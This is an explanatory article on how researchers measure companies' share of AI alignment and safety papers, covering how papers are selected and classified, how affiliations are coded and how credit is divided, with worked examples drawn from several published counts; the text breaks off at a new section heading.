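# Measuring industry's share of AI alignment research: which papers count, and whose they are

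## What an industry share of alignment research is

The industry share of alignment research is the fraction of the field's papers that come from companies rather than universities, nonprofits or governments. Published counts differ widely. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), companies account for about a third of the AI safety papers. In a count from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research output, the ten most prolific companies together account for about 3%. Both figures are derived, since neither source prints a percentage. The two counts cover nearly the same years, and the gap is not due to an arithmetic error.

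Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend and in keeping with human values. It includes work on systems that might deceive the people who oversee them. Most counts group it with other AI safety research, such as work on unwanted bias and robustness to hostile input, so a figure for "safety papers" often has to stand in for one for alignment papers.

People usually ask for the share because they want to know who does this research and whether it is moving between universities and companies. Strauss and colleagues worry about a move towards companies. Company staff can see user logs, incident reports and training data that outsiders cannot, and they have commercial reasons not to publish findings that might hurt a product. But a rising share could also be good news if it meant companies had begun to put real effort into a problem they used to leave to others. Which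 reading is right depends on what the companies study and how much of it they publish, and a share of papers doesn't measure either.

### The share as a fraction

Written out, the figure is simple:

industry share = credit given to companies ÷ all credit in the selected papers

The definition uses the word "credit" because one paper can have authors from both a company and a university. If each of 1,000 papers carries one unit of credit and companies receive 250 of those units, the industry share is 25%.

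A falling industry share of alignment research does not necessarily mean that companies are pulling back, because their output can grow while other researchers' output grows faster. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows this pattern for safety organisations and their funders, though not for companies as such. It counted 5 conference papers linked to those bodies in 2019 and 150 in 2026. Their share of all the safety papers it could check still fell from 5 of 9 to about 16% (derived), because researchers without such links had started to write far more.

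The denominators also differ widely. Strauss and colleagues selected 1,178 safety papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The LessWrong post includes 2,328 for 2019 to 2026, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* includes about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023.

### One paper through five steps

Suppose four researchers write a paper on how to tell when a language model is hiding its goals. Alvarez, the first author, is a doctoral student who lists a university as an affiliation. Brandt lists the same university and a company. Chen lists a nonprofit institute, and Dube, the last author, lists the same company as Brandt. The order matters because in machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it, though several authors may be marked in a footnote as equal contributors.

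Anyone making the count starts by collecting a corpus, the set of papers they will then sort by topic. The invented paper could enter a corpus in more than one way. In May its authors post it on arXiv, a free online repository with more than three million articles. It is then a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review. Volunteer moderators check only that each submission is a scientific paper, and one former astrophysics moderator told Physics Today that he used to spend about 30 seconds on each. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 computer-science articles for that year.

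The same month, the authors send the paper to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Researchers in this field publish their leading results at conferences more than in journals, and the big conferences run peer review much as journals do. Other researchers judge each submission, and more senior researchers, called area chairs, oversee the reviewers. Under NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), reviewers get an anonymous copy, so they should not learn from it who employs the authors. The handbook also forbids authors to add or remove names after an early deadline, but they may still change the order, which can move a paper from one sector to another in a count that goes by first authors. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025, or about a quarter, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee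 Chairs* (2025).

If reviewers reject the invented paper, it never enters a corpus like the one behind the LessWrong post, which consists of the 55,794 papers that three conferences accepted. It may still enter a corpus built from a database. The database that comes up most often is OpenAlex, a nonprofit's catalogue of scholarly works, their authors and their institutions, which anyone can use without a subscription. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, put its size at 271.3 million works in November 2025.

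The next step is to select papers by topic. There are tens of thousands of papers, too many to read, so most counts rely on a tool that sorts them by title and abstract. Strauss and colleagues searched for words such as "alignment" and "oversight" and then had a language model check the results. ETO trained a classifier, a program that learns from hand-labelled examples which papers belong. Even experts would not all choose the same papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), an analysis of 6,442 conference papers, describes one community that works on deceptive systems and existential risk and another that works on bias and present harms, and finds that they disagree about what alignment means.

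Precision and recall measure how well such a tool works. Precision is the share of the papers it selects that belong, and recall is the share of all the papers that belong that it selects. ETO's *Documentation* for its underlying corpus gives the safety classifier a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%, measured against human readers' labels. If 1,000 papers in the corpus were about safety, the classifier would find 798 of them and miss 202 at those rates. It would also select about 294 that don't belong, for a total of about 1,092 (derived). That total is only 9% too high, but more than a quarter of the papers in it don't belong.

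The tool's errors distort the measured industry share only if companies' share of the misclassified papers differs from their share of the true safety papers. If companies wrote 30% of the true safety papers and 30% of the papers the tool wrongly included or missed, the measured share is still 30%. If they wrote only 10% of the wrongly included papers, and those make up about a quarter of the selection, the measured share drops to about 25% (derived), although the true share is still 30%. The tool's overall precision and recall don't distinguish these cases because they don't measure who wrote the misclassified papers.

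The invented paper qualifies because its abstract contains the word "oversight". Someone must then read its affiliations. An affiliation is an organisation an author names on the paper. An author may name more than one, and they need not include the author's current employer. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the public site where its counts appear, gives the example of a professor who publishes an article from the University of Texas and later moves to Tokyo. The article still counts as Texas's. Likewise, if Dube leaves the company next year for a university post, this paper still counts as company work.

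At scale, software reads the affiliations, and it makes the same two kinds of error as a topic classifier, missing some papers and wrongly including others. Borrego and Urbano describe a test on the École des Ponts, a French engineering school. OpenAlex returned 93% of the school's known output, which is good recall, but 24% of the documents it returned for the school belonged to other institutions, so precision was only 76%.

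The next step is to assign each author's organisation to a sector: university, company, nonprofit or government. Most counts use the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public list of more than 116,000 organisations. ROR gives each organisation a type, such as Education or Company, and an identifier, so that "UC Berkeley" and "University of California, Berkeley" are counted as one place. OpenAlex copies these types. According to OpenAlex's *Institution types*, every institution has exactly one type, and "company" means a for-profit firm, from Google to a small biotech business. Alvarez is therefore in the university sector, Dube in the company sector and Chen in the nonprofit sector.

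Even Chen's classification depends on the study, because some studies use only two groups. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) count only ROR's Company type as industry and everything else as academic, which groups Chen's institute with the universities. This doesn't affect the numerator of an industry share, but it would mislead a reader who took the remainder to be the universities' share. Brandt is harder to classify, having named both a university and a company, so whoever makes the count has to pick one or split the credit between them.

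The last step is to divide the credit. Under the any-author rule, which requires only one company author, the invented paper counts in full for industry. It counts for nothing under the first-author rule, because Alvarez is at a university, or under the all-author rule, which requires every author to name a company. Fractional counting gives each of the four authors a quarter of the paper, so the companies' credit is 0.5 if Brandt is assigned to the company, 0.25 if Brandt is assigned to the university, and 0.375 if Brandt's quarter is split evenly between them. One paper can therefore add anything from zero to one to the numerator, even when nobody disputes the facts on its title page.

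### Papers, people, money and influence

Even a careful share of papers is not a share of researchers, though people often quote it as one. Some company researchers publish nothing, while a senior researcher who advises ten student projects may appear on ten papers. In the LessWrong post's corpus, Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers but had authors on 107, and the post attributes the difference to how often company researchers co-author and mentor work that others lead. Publication policy can also change while the staff stays the same. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's generative-AI papers between 2023 and 2024, and they point to press reports that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. ETO's counts leave out unpublished work, and ETO cannot tell how much there is.

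Poor data make it hard to fix this by counting people directly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a headcount on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on guesses about what fraction of the staff at each non-technical organisation worked on AI safety, and its compiler acknowledged that some of those guesses may have been too high.

Counting papers by affiliation doesn't measure who funds the research or how much they spend. A grant-maker can pay for a university paper without any of its staff appearing as authors. The LessWrong post tracks funders separately, using the acknowledgements, and lists Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, for 120 of the safety papers and the next philanthropic funder for 10. A count by affiliation would credit those papers to the authors' institutions. Papers also vary widely in cost. A theoretical argument may take one person a few months, while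 an experiment that trains a large model may take a team and a great deal of computing time, but each counts as one paper. Companies' share of the papers could therefore be much smaller or larger than their share of the spending.

Citations offer some evidence of influence, though they are a rough measure of it. Strauss and colleagues compared five companies with six American universities across all generative-AI research, a much wider field than safety, and divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The companies had about 30% of the papers and about 60% of the citations (derived). Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. It could therefore be fair to say either that companies do about a third of this research or that they do most of the research that other researchers use.

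The citation share depends heavily on a handful of papers. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback has some 13,000 citations, and Strauss and colleagues note that it seems to be missing from their data. Adding this one paper to the roughly five thousand in the data would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to nearly 31,000, and the companies' share of all citations from 60% to about 63% (derived). Citation counts also give no extra weight to whoever had an idea first. Strauss and colleagues point out that universities often establish the basic concepts that company researchers later apply and refine. A paper may also change how a company trains its models without anyone there citing it in a paper.

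## Which papers count as alignment research

Nobody keeps an official list of alignment papers. As ETO points out, AI safety has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main repositories, so anyone counting its papers has to define the field first. A definition can depend on what a paper is about, why it was written, which researchers consider it part of their field, or whether anyone uses it to make systems safer. A paper on catching a model that lies to its overseers would normally count under all four definitions. A lot of other work would count under some but not others, and companies do much more of some of that work than of the rest.

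Four invented papers show where the disagreements lie:

- A paper on learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a chatbot, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The main result is a more helpful chatbot.
- An adversarial attack on an image classifier. The researchers alter a photograph so slightly that a person would not notice, and the program mislabels it.
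- A fairness audit, which tests whether a lender's model turns down creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group more often than others.
- An interpretability study, which works out how a language model adds two numbers. Its authors find the question interesting and never mention safety.

### Four kinds of definition

Most counts classify papers by subject matter, because a title and abstract usually reveal it. Whoever does the counting lists the topics that qualify, and the result depends on that list. Strauss and colleagues used eight categories. Their alignment category includes making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", so the human-feedback paper qualifies even if it improves only helpfulness. Their testing category includes measuring what a model can do as well as what might go wrong with it. The paper on the image-classifier attack would probably not be categorized at all,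 because the corpus consists of papers that mention terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer".

A definition by stated motive would count a paper if its authors present it as a contribution to safety. It would exclude an interpretability study that doesn't mention safety, but include the same experiment if another team published it with one sentence about detecting deception. The main weakness of this definition is that authors can easily add or leave out such a sentence. Groups also describe their work differently. Researchers who audit a model for fairness plainly want to prevent harm, but they may never call that "safety".

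Going by community means counting the papers that safety researchers regard as their own literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) came close to this in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which compared the topics of safety and ethics research. For ethics, they took 1,770 papers from two conferences. They explain that safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started with 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from selected laboratories and individuals, leaving out papers that did not focus on safety. The laboratories include Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, as well as university groups and nonprofits.

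Selecting papers from a list of who publishes safety work is a reasonable way to compare topics, but it would make an industry share circular. About 78% of the safety papers (derived) came in through such a list, so adding or dropping a large company would directly change the share. It is also hard to say who belongs to the community. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, 83.1% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. Yet among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched keywords from both fields.

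Use is probably closest to what people care about, and it is the hardest to observe. The human-feedback paper would count if developers later used its method to train models to refuse dangerous requests. The audit would count if the lender fixed its model. Nobody can know this when a paper comes out, and outsiders may never learn it. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) examined one trace of use, about 32 million citations from patents to papers, and found that company patents seldom cite research on the ethical and social side of AI. But a company can change how it trains a model without patenting anything, so patent citations would miss many uses.

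| Paper | Subject matter | Stated motive | Community | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback for a helpful chatbot | In if alignment includes helpfulness | Out, unless the authors mention safety | Depends on who wrote it or took it up | In if developers use it to reduce harm |
| Attack on an image classifier | In if robustness is on the list | Depends on the introduction | Usually out; closer to computer vision and security | In if developers use it to harden a system |
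| Fairness audit | In if bias is on the list | In for "preventing harm", often out for "safety" | Usually out; closer to AI ethics | In if someone corrects the model |
| Interpretability without a safety motive | In if interpretability is on the list | Out | In if safety researchers take it up | Unknown at publication |

In practice the kinds mix, because a topic list often contains words about purpose, such as "reducing harms", and a tool that reads only abstracts will pick up stated motives whether or not anyone intended it to.

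### ETO's written definition

ETO has published the most detailed subject-matter definition of any of these counts. It covers research that aims to make AI systems carry out their "intended functions" in real use while keeping harmful side effects small. Its rationale is that a system can do well in the laboratory but badly elsewhere, because real data differ from the training data or someone feeds it malicious inputs. Staff at ETO's parent centre at Georgetown tested the definition by labelling articles and revised it over several rounds.

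Topics that usually qualify include robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values and intentions, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. ETO also counts work on specifying goals, testing deployed systems, training users and developers, and building AI that coordinates well with people.

Fairness research counts because of the words "intended functions". Developers rarely write down everything they intend, so ETO assumes that they do not intend what a reasonable outsider would condemn. A credit-scoring model that illegally discriminates is therefore malfunctioning, as is a self-driving car that kills someone. On this reading, the fairness audit is as much a safety paper as the attack on the image classifier. The interpretability study also qualifies, whatever its authors intended, because explainability is on the list.

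The human-feedback paper is harder to classify, and careful readers could easily disagree about it. The list includes alignment with human intentions but not general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, and ETO considers a paper less likely to qualify if its case rests on benchmark gains.

ETO requires safety to be a paper's main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated article is not enough. The link to safe deployment must also be direct, which excludes indirect effects such as the possibility that widespread AI might eventually destabilise certain governments. An article on how to make a system follow utilitarian values probably qualifies, but one arguing that utilitarianism is the better ethical theory for AI developers probably does not. ETO ordinarily leaves out most privacy-preserving machine learning, studies of AI research itself and research agendas, and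 it treats public-policy papers as less likely to qualify.

A broad definition can still leave out papers that a narrower one includes. On a plain reading of its rules, ETO would ordinarily exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set out much of the field's technical programme, because it is a research agenda. A count that includes thousands of papers on robustness and bias would also omit much of the work relevant to someone worried mainly about AI's long-run effect on political institutions.

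ETO describes the definition as "broad by design". There is no agreed standard for what AI safety is, so ETO wanted to cover many plausible views. It warns readers with a more specific view that its figures may not describe the research they have in mind.

### Definitions centred on large-scale risk

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a much narrower definition, and had language models sort each of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025 into one of four classes. The safety class covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to guard against dangers such as misuse, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction and other catastrophic risks. Work on discrimination and privacy loss goes in an ethics class, work on robustness and explanation for narrow or deployed models goes in a reliability class, and everything else counts as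 general machine learning.

Under these rules, the fairness audit moves to ethics and the attack on the image classifier moves to reliability. The other two papers are harder to place because both concern language models, which may count as highly capable, but neither is about protecting anyone from large-scale risk.

The safety class contains 2,182 papers, about 3.1% of the total (derived), and its share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Some of that rise may be due to the words "highly capable" in the class's definition. Few models in 2020 would meet a standard set by the models of 2025, so the class could exclude a paper on overseeing an early language model but include a similar paper written five years later.

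ETO's field looks quite different. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 AI safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The prominent clusters included algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning, data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) and detecting inputs unlike the training data. Many of those papers would fall into Silva's ethics or reliability classes. ETO's 2% is not comparable with Silva's 3.1%, because ETO started from a vast database and Silva from ten selective conferences.

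Comparing broad and narrow definitions within one corpus isolates the effect of breadth. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* sorted its 6,442 papers by keyword into 2,874 that matched only safety terms, 2,959 that matched only ethics terms and 609 that matched both. Dropping the ethics-only papers would leave 3,483, a cut of 46% (derived).

### Why breadth moves the industry share

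Such a cut changes the industry share only if companies' part in the dropped papers differs from their part in the rest. The overall share is a weighted average of the shares in each subfield:

s = Σ wₖ × sₖ

Here s is the field's industry share, wₖ is the fraction of its papers in subfield k, and sₖ is the industry share within that subfield. The weights wₖ add to one. The formula is the definition of industry share with the papers grouped by subfield.

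Suppose companies wrote 200 of 400 alignment papers (50%) and 60 of 600 fairness papers (10%). Someone who counts only alignment papers reports an industry share of 50%. Someone who counts both reports 26% (260 of 1,000), even though the two people agree on who wrote every paper. If the second person then adds another 1,000 fairness papers with the same 10% company share, the combined share drops to 18%, while the company share of alignment papers stays at 50%.

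Adding a subfield changes industry's overall share by the subfield's weight times the difference between industry's share of the subfield and its previous overall share. In the example, that is 0.6 × (10% − 50%), or minus 24 percentage points. A large subfield therefore changes the overall share little if companies write about the same proportion of it as of everything else, and a small one changes it little even if they write none of it.

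A broader definition can also raise industry's share if it counts topics that companies have commercial reasons to study, such as helpfulness or tests of what models can do. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, filed 31 of 80 company papers under improving human feedback, so a stricter view of that topic could remove more than a third of the companies' apparent safety output. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, one of the team acknowledged that the best category isn't always clear for papers that touch several areas. One paper they had filed under human feedback was about "prover-verifier games", in which a model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check.

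### What companies and universities write about

Industry's share does differ between subfields in real data. Strauss and colleagues found company safety research concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation. Ethics and bias was mostly a university subject, and they even write that only academic researchers now give it attention.

They also searched all the generative-AI papers for particular risks and settings. These searches were separate from the eight safety categories, so only some of the resulting papers are also in the safety set. The counts below are fractional, and the company shares are derived.

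| Topic of search | Company papers | University papers | Company share | Part classed as safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 24 | 28 | 46% | 55% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 40% | 94% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 32% | 85% |
| Behaviour (flattery, persuasion, gaming of rewards) | 6 | 16 | 27% | 38% |
| Commercial uses | 5 | 16 | 24% | 28% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 20% | 18% |
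| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 15% | 26% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 13% | 38% |

Counting only the accuracy papers puts the companies' share at 46%. Adding the misinformation papers lowers it to about 28% (derived, ignoring any overlap between the two searches). Several rows contain very few papers, and one more company paper on copyright would raise the companies' share of that topic from 40% to 50%. But the difference between accuracy and misinformation is too large for a paper or two to explain.

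For the whole safety set, the same method of dividing credit gives companies 255 papers and universities 438, an industry share of 36.8% (derived). Removing the ethics-and-bias papers would raise that share if companies wrote less than 36.8% of them. The exact rise can't be calculated, because the published chart of categories omits any category in which an institution has fewer than ten papers, and the omitted papers could include a good part of the companies' work on bias. The table below uses the formula to give a range, with assumed values for both the size of the ethics-and-bias category and the companies' part in it.

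| Ethics and bias as a fraction of the safety set | Share without it, if companies wrote none of it | Share without it, if companies wrote a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 38% |
| 10% | 41% | 40% |
| 20% | 46% | 43% |

A plausible change of definition therefore moves this share by one to nine percentage points. That is a real difference, but it is far smaller than the gap between the share here (about a third) and the share for the ten most prolific companies in ETO's count (about 3%). The choice of institutions must also matter a great deal, since this comparison has only eleven and ETO's includes organisations around the world.

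Removing a category also causes a problem because each paper could go into only one. Strauss and colleagues observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be dealt with before release. A university team that measures how a model treats different ethnic groups will probably land in ethics and bias, while a company team that trains a model to be even-handed may land in alignment. If so, some of the apparent division of labour comes from how the two groups describe similar work. The name of the field isn't settled either. Strauss and colleagues first labelled 1,178 papers "safety and reliability", then changed the label to "risk and reliability" in the peer-reviewed version they published in 2026.

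### Responsible AI up to 2022

In an older and much larger study, Ahmed and colleagues looked at "responsible AI", which they use to mean research on AI's ethical, social and legal dimensions. Companies seem to do less in this part of the field than in any other. The researchers compared about 680,000 peer-reviewed papers from firms that held at least one AI patent with about 5.3 million from 100 leading American universities, all from 2010 to 2022. They used a trained classifier, a keyword search and a language model to find the responsible-AI papers.

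Companies had a substantial presence in conventional AI research and a modest one in responsible AI. The study found the same contrast when it compared conferences in the two areas. Of the firms that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published some on responsible AI. This is a share of firms, so it is unrelated to the "third of safety papers" in other counts. Company papers also covered fewer topics, with less on moral questions and environmental effects. Some leading firms, however, published about as much responsible-AI research as elite universities.

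This seems to contradict Strauss and colleagues, who found that 16% of company papers on generative AI concerned safety and reliability, against 12% of university papers. Different definitions probably explain part of the discrepancy. Alignment and testing, the companies' main safety subjects, make up much of the field as Strauss and colleagues define it, but at most a part of it as Ahmed and colleagues do. The samples also differed. Ahmed and colleagues included any firm with an AI patent and counted only peer-reviewed work, while Strauss and colleagues picked five leading AI developers. The two studies alone can't show how much each difference contributes.

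These results also describe a period before most of the current safety literature existed, and company involvement was already changing. Ahmed and colleagues cite Stanford's 2022 AI Index, which reported that the number of papers with industry co-authors at leading responsible-AI conferences rose 71% in one year. Their own results are good evidence that a count weighted towards ethics would have given companies a low share in the 2010s, but weak evidence about companies' share now.

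### Broad or narrow

Much of the case for a broad definition is practical. Safety and ethics researchers often study the same thing under different names. Interpretability work in one group overlaps with transparency work in the other, and both groups worry about whether people can supervise complex systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in both their sets of papers. If the work overlaps this much, a line between the fields will separate papers that use similar methods on similar problems, and which side a paper falls on will depend on small differences in wording.

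But research areas can overlap and still focus mainly on different problems. A reader who wants to know who is working on controlling systems more capable than people learns very little from a total made up largely of papers on credit scoring and mislabelled photographs. ETO more or less concedes this in its warning to readers with a specific concern.

Silva argues for a broad definition on different grounds: choosing a narrow one means deciding whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Most of the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish have thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for racial discrimination. Silva names NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. Researchers who take their definition of safety from those frameworks are measuring companies' share of a field that companies helped to define. That is a reason to doubt that industry's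 share under a narrow definition shows how responsibly companies behave.

Some of Silva's evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, against 78% of the ethics papers, but the sorting rules had already put papers mainly about such harms in the ethics class. Stronger evidence comes from the 254 papers focused on race, which were counted regardless of class. Only 3 of them described racial harm in terms of safety. Researchers themselves were keeping the two subjects apart, so a definition based on stated motive would also separate them.

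The best reason to prefer a narrow definition is that, with fewer subfields, a change in industry's share is less likely to come from a change in the mix of topics. Some safety researchers would add that ethics papers often call for justice or inclusion without giving engineers anything they can build, so counting them as safety work overstates technical progress. Critics answer that concentrating on speculative catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. Neither argument settles what a count should include, because both are about which research deserves support.

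A narrow count also has practical problems. It requires a definition of "highly capable", which shifts as models improve. It also tends to exclude groundwork, such as a method for explaining a small image classifier that may later help someone inspect a large language model but counts as reliability research when it is published.

Much of this disagreement would matter less if researchers always reported the number of papers and the industry share for each subfield. Readers who care only about catastrophic risk could then exclude fairness papers, and readers who agree with Silva could include them, without collecting the papers again. Researchers would still have to decide how to classify the paper on the helpful chatbot.

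## Sorting papers with keywords, trained classifiers and language models

Two people who agree on a definition can still select different papers if they use different tools to apply it. The usual tools are a list of keywords, a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples, and a language model with written instructions, and many counts combine two of these. All three make mistakes, and may make more on one sector's papers than on another's.

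### Keywords

A keyword search selects any paper that contains a term from a list, which its writer usually adjusts after looking at some of the results. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, tuned queries for eleven subfields until about 90% of a sample of each query's results looked relevant. This measured precision but not recall, which would have required finding the relevant papers that the queries missed. Tuning for precision alone tends to favour papers that use a field's standard vocabulary, and it can remove whole topics. Juric and colleagues left out research on verifying AI systems because they could not find a query that gave clean results.

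For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the posts on the three companies' websites by hand for links to papers. They also used a program to find arXiv papers with a safety term in the title and a first author from one of the companies. They then read the title and abstract of each candidate, and more of the paper if they were unsure, to decide whether it belonged.

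Their first version, in September 2024, had 61 papers because an error in their code had dropped some. The corrected version had 80 and a different mix of topics. Human feedback gained ten papers and rose from 34% to 39% of the set, while interpretability gained two and fell from 28% to 24% (derived).

In the LessWrong discussion of the study, a reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work estimated that the data lacked about half of it. The reader listed three missing papers, two more that would count under a looser definition, and two blog posts that seemed comparable to some Anthropic updates in the data. A team member replied that most of these had neither a search term in the title nor a link on the company's website, and agreed that this was a limitation of the method. The team would not add them because doing so would be ad hoc and treat the companies inconsistently. For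 the blog posts, the team had let each company decide what to call a paper, and Anthropic called its updates papers on its website.

Refusing to add the papers was reasonable. A second search for only Google DeepMind's work would raise its recall but not the other companies', which may make a comparison among the three less accurate even though the list is more complete. But leaving the list alone doesn't make recall equal either, since the website search works best for a company that links to all its papers and often uses the word "paper". Searching again for all three companies with a longer list of terms would have been a fairer response to the complaint.

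The study has no university papers, so it can't give an industry share by itself. Comparing its 80 papers with a university total from a more thorough search could understate industry's share.

### Keywords followed by a language model

A longer keyword list finds more relevant papers but also more irrelevant ones, so some researchers add a second step to remove those. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller took 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms from surveys of the two fields. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, and a paper needed to match only one term to pass this first step.

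Which papers pass this step depends heavily on the exact wording of the keyword list. Of the four invented papers, the one on the helpful chatbot would pass because the list includes "human feedback", and so would the study of how a model adds numbers, because the list includes "interpretability". The fairness audit could match any of a dozen terms, such as "disparate impact" or "racial bias". The paper on attacking an image classifier might be missed, because the list has "AI robustness", "adversarial testing" and "jailbreaking" but lacks "adversarial attack" and "adversarial example", the usual terms for its subject.

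Roytburg and Miller tested the list on 225 hand-labelled papers: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. It matched 90.7% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. The false-positive rate, the fraction of papers that don't belong but match anyway, was 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. These rates probably don't hold for the whole corpus. The relevant papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the terms, which inflates the recall. The false-positive rates look too high, because only 11,831 papers in the full corpus, less than 12%, matched any term.

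The next step was to send those 11,831 papers to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, in batches of eight. The instructions told the model to accept a paper only if its main contribution was to AI safety or AI ethics. They excluded ordinary cybersecurity, for example, and datasets or surveys without a new contribution to either field. For each paper the model returned a yes or no, a category, a confidence score and a short reason. It kept 6,442 papers, but the fraction it kept varied widely between conferences (percentages derived):

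| Conference | All papers | Matched a keyword | Kept by the model | Part of matches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 98% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 90% |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 76% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 53% |
| Language-processing conferences | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 35% |
| Three safety and ethics conferences | 1,603 | 1,518 | 1,461 | 96% |

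The figure for the language-processing conferences may be low because many language researchers build programs to detect hate speech and misinformation. Both terms are on the ethics list, but under the instructions these programs would count as applying AI to another problem. The difference between ICLR and NeurIPS is more surprising, because the two conferences publish much the same kind of research. NeurIPS papers matched a keyword more than twice as often, and the model then rejected nearly half of the matches. After both steps, the selected fractions are fairly close, at 5.7% for ICLR and 6.7% for NeurIPS.

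Keywords alone would therefore give a very different set of papers. Papers from language-processing conferences make up 52% of the keyword matches but only 33% of the final selection (derived). If companies write a smaller share of the selected papers at those conferences than elsewhere, the keyword-only set would show a lower industry share, even with the same definition and corpus.

To check the model, Roytburg and Miller sampled 120 of its decisions and had two people make the same judgements. The people agreed closely with each other and with the model. But every paper in the sample had already matched a keyword, so the check could not detect safety papers that the keywords had missed. Losses also accumulate across steps, so if keywords catch 90% of the safety papers and a model keeps 90% of those, the combined recall is 81%.

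Strauss and colleagues used the same two steps with much more general words, including "control", "evaluation", "testing" and "risk". Filtering by these words removed only about half of their generative-AI papers, and an OpenAI model then removed around two-thirds of the rest. Before this sorting, they had also treated the sectors differently by requiring papers from OpenAlex, but not research from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites, to mention a term such as "language model". A study of how an image model works could therefore be included if it came from OpenAI but excluded if it came from Stanford.

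This would tend to raise the industry share, though it's hard to say by how much. Anthropic and OpenAI together have only about 8% of the company credit in the wider set of generative-AI papers (derived). They probably have more of the credit for safety papers, where the unequal test would matter.

### A trained classifier

ETO instead trained a classifier to imitate people applying its broad definition. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Other researchers at the same centre then labelled 256 of them again, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. This is modest, because two readers who each marked three articles in ten at random would agree on 58% (derived).

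A few thousand examples are not many to train on, so ETO used weak supervision, in which people write rough rules that label a much larger set of articles automatically. It worked as follows:

1. Staff combined the 2,806 labelled articles with 15,000 unlabelled ones about AI. They used 15% to develop the rules, 15% for testing and 70% for training.
2. They assembled 83 rules. Of these, 69 look for particular words, patterns, publication venues or years. The other 14 depend on which cluster of similarly worded articles an article falls into. As ETO explains, software suggested some of the rules, and staff kept only those with a precision of at least 74% on the development articles.
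3. The software applied the rules and combined their results into one provisional label per article. About five rules applied to the average article, and they contradicted each other for roughly one article in ten.
4. ETO fitted a logistic regression, a formula that weighs an article's features and gives a probability, to the provisional labels. Tested against the staff's own labels, it had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%.
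5. ETO ran the finished classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

The venue rules could easily affect one sector more than another. If a rule favours articles from a certain workshop, recall will be higher for researchers who publish there. ETO reports the classifier's overall precision and recall but doesn't break them down by sector.

The test articles also differed from the database as a whole. ETO's published scores imply that about 31% of them were safety research and that the classifier wrongly accepted about 13% of the rest (derived). If it accepted 13% of all the irrelevant AI articles in the database, safety would appear to be more than a tenth of AI research, but ETO puts it at about 2%. The test must have contained an unusual number of borderline articles, which makes sense because staff had gathered many of the test articles from places where safety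 research was likely to turn up. Because of this difference, the classifier's precision on the full database could be well above or below 73.1%.

ETO can also miss safety papers at an earlier step, when a separate classifier decides whether an article is about AI. Safety papers rejected there never reach the safety classifier, and the 79.8% figure probably leaves most of them out.

For some newer subjects, such as chip design, ETO has switched to a language model. ETO uses one prompt to get a one-sentence summary of the article and a second to check whether the summary fits the subject. This took far fewer hand-labelled examples than training a classifier would have.

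### Language models on their own

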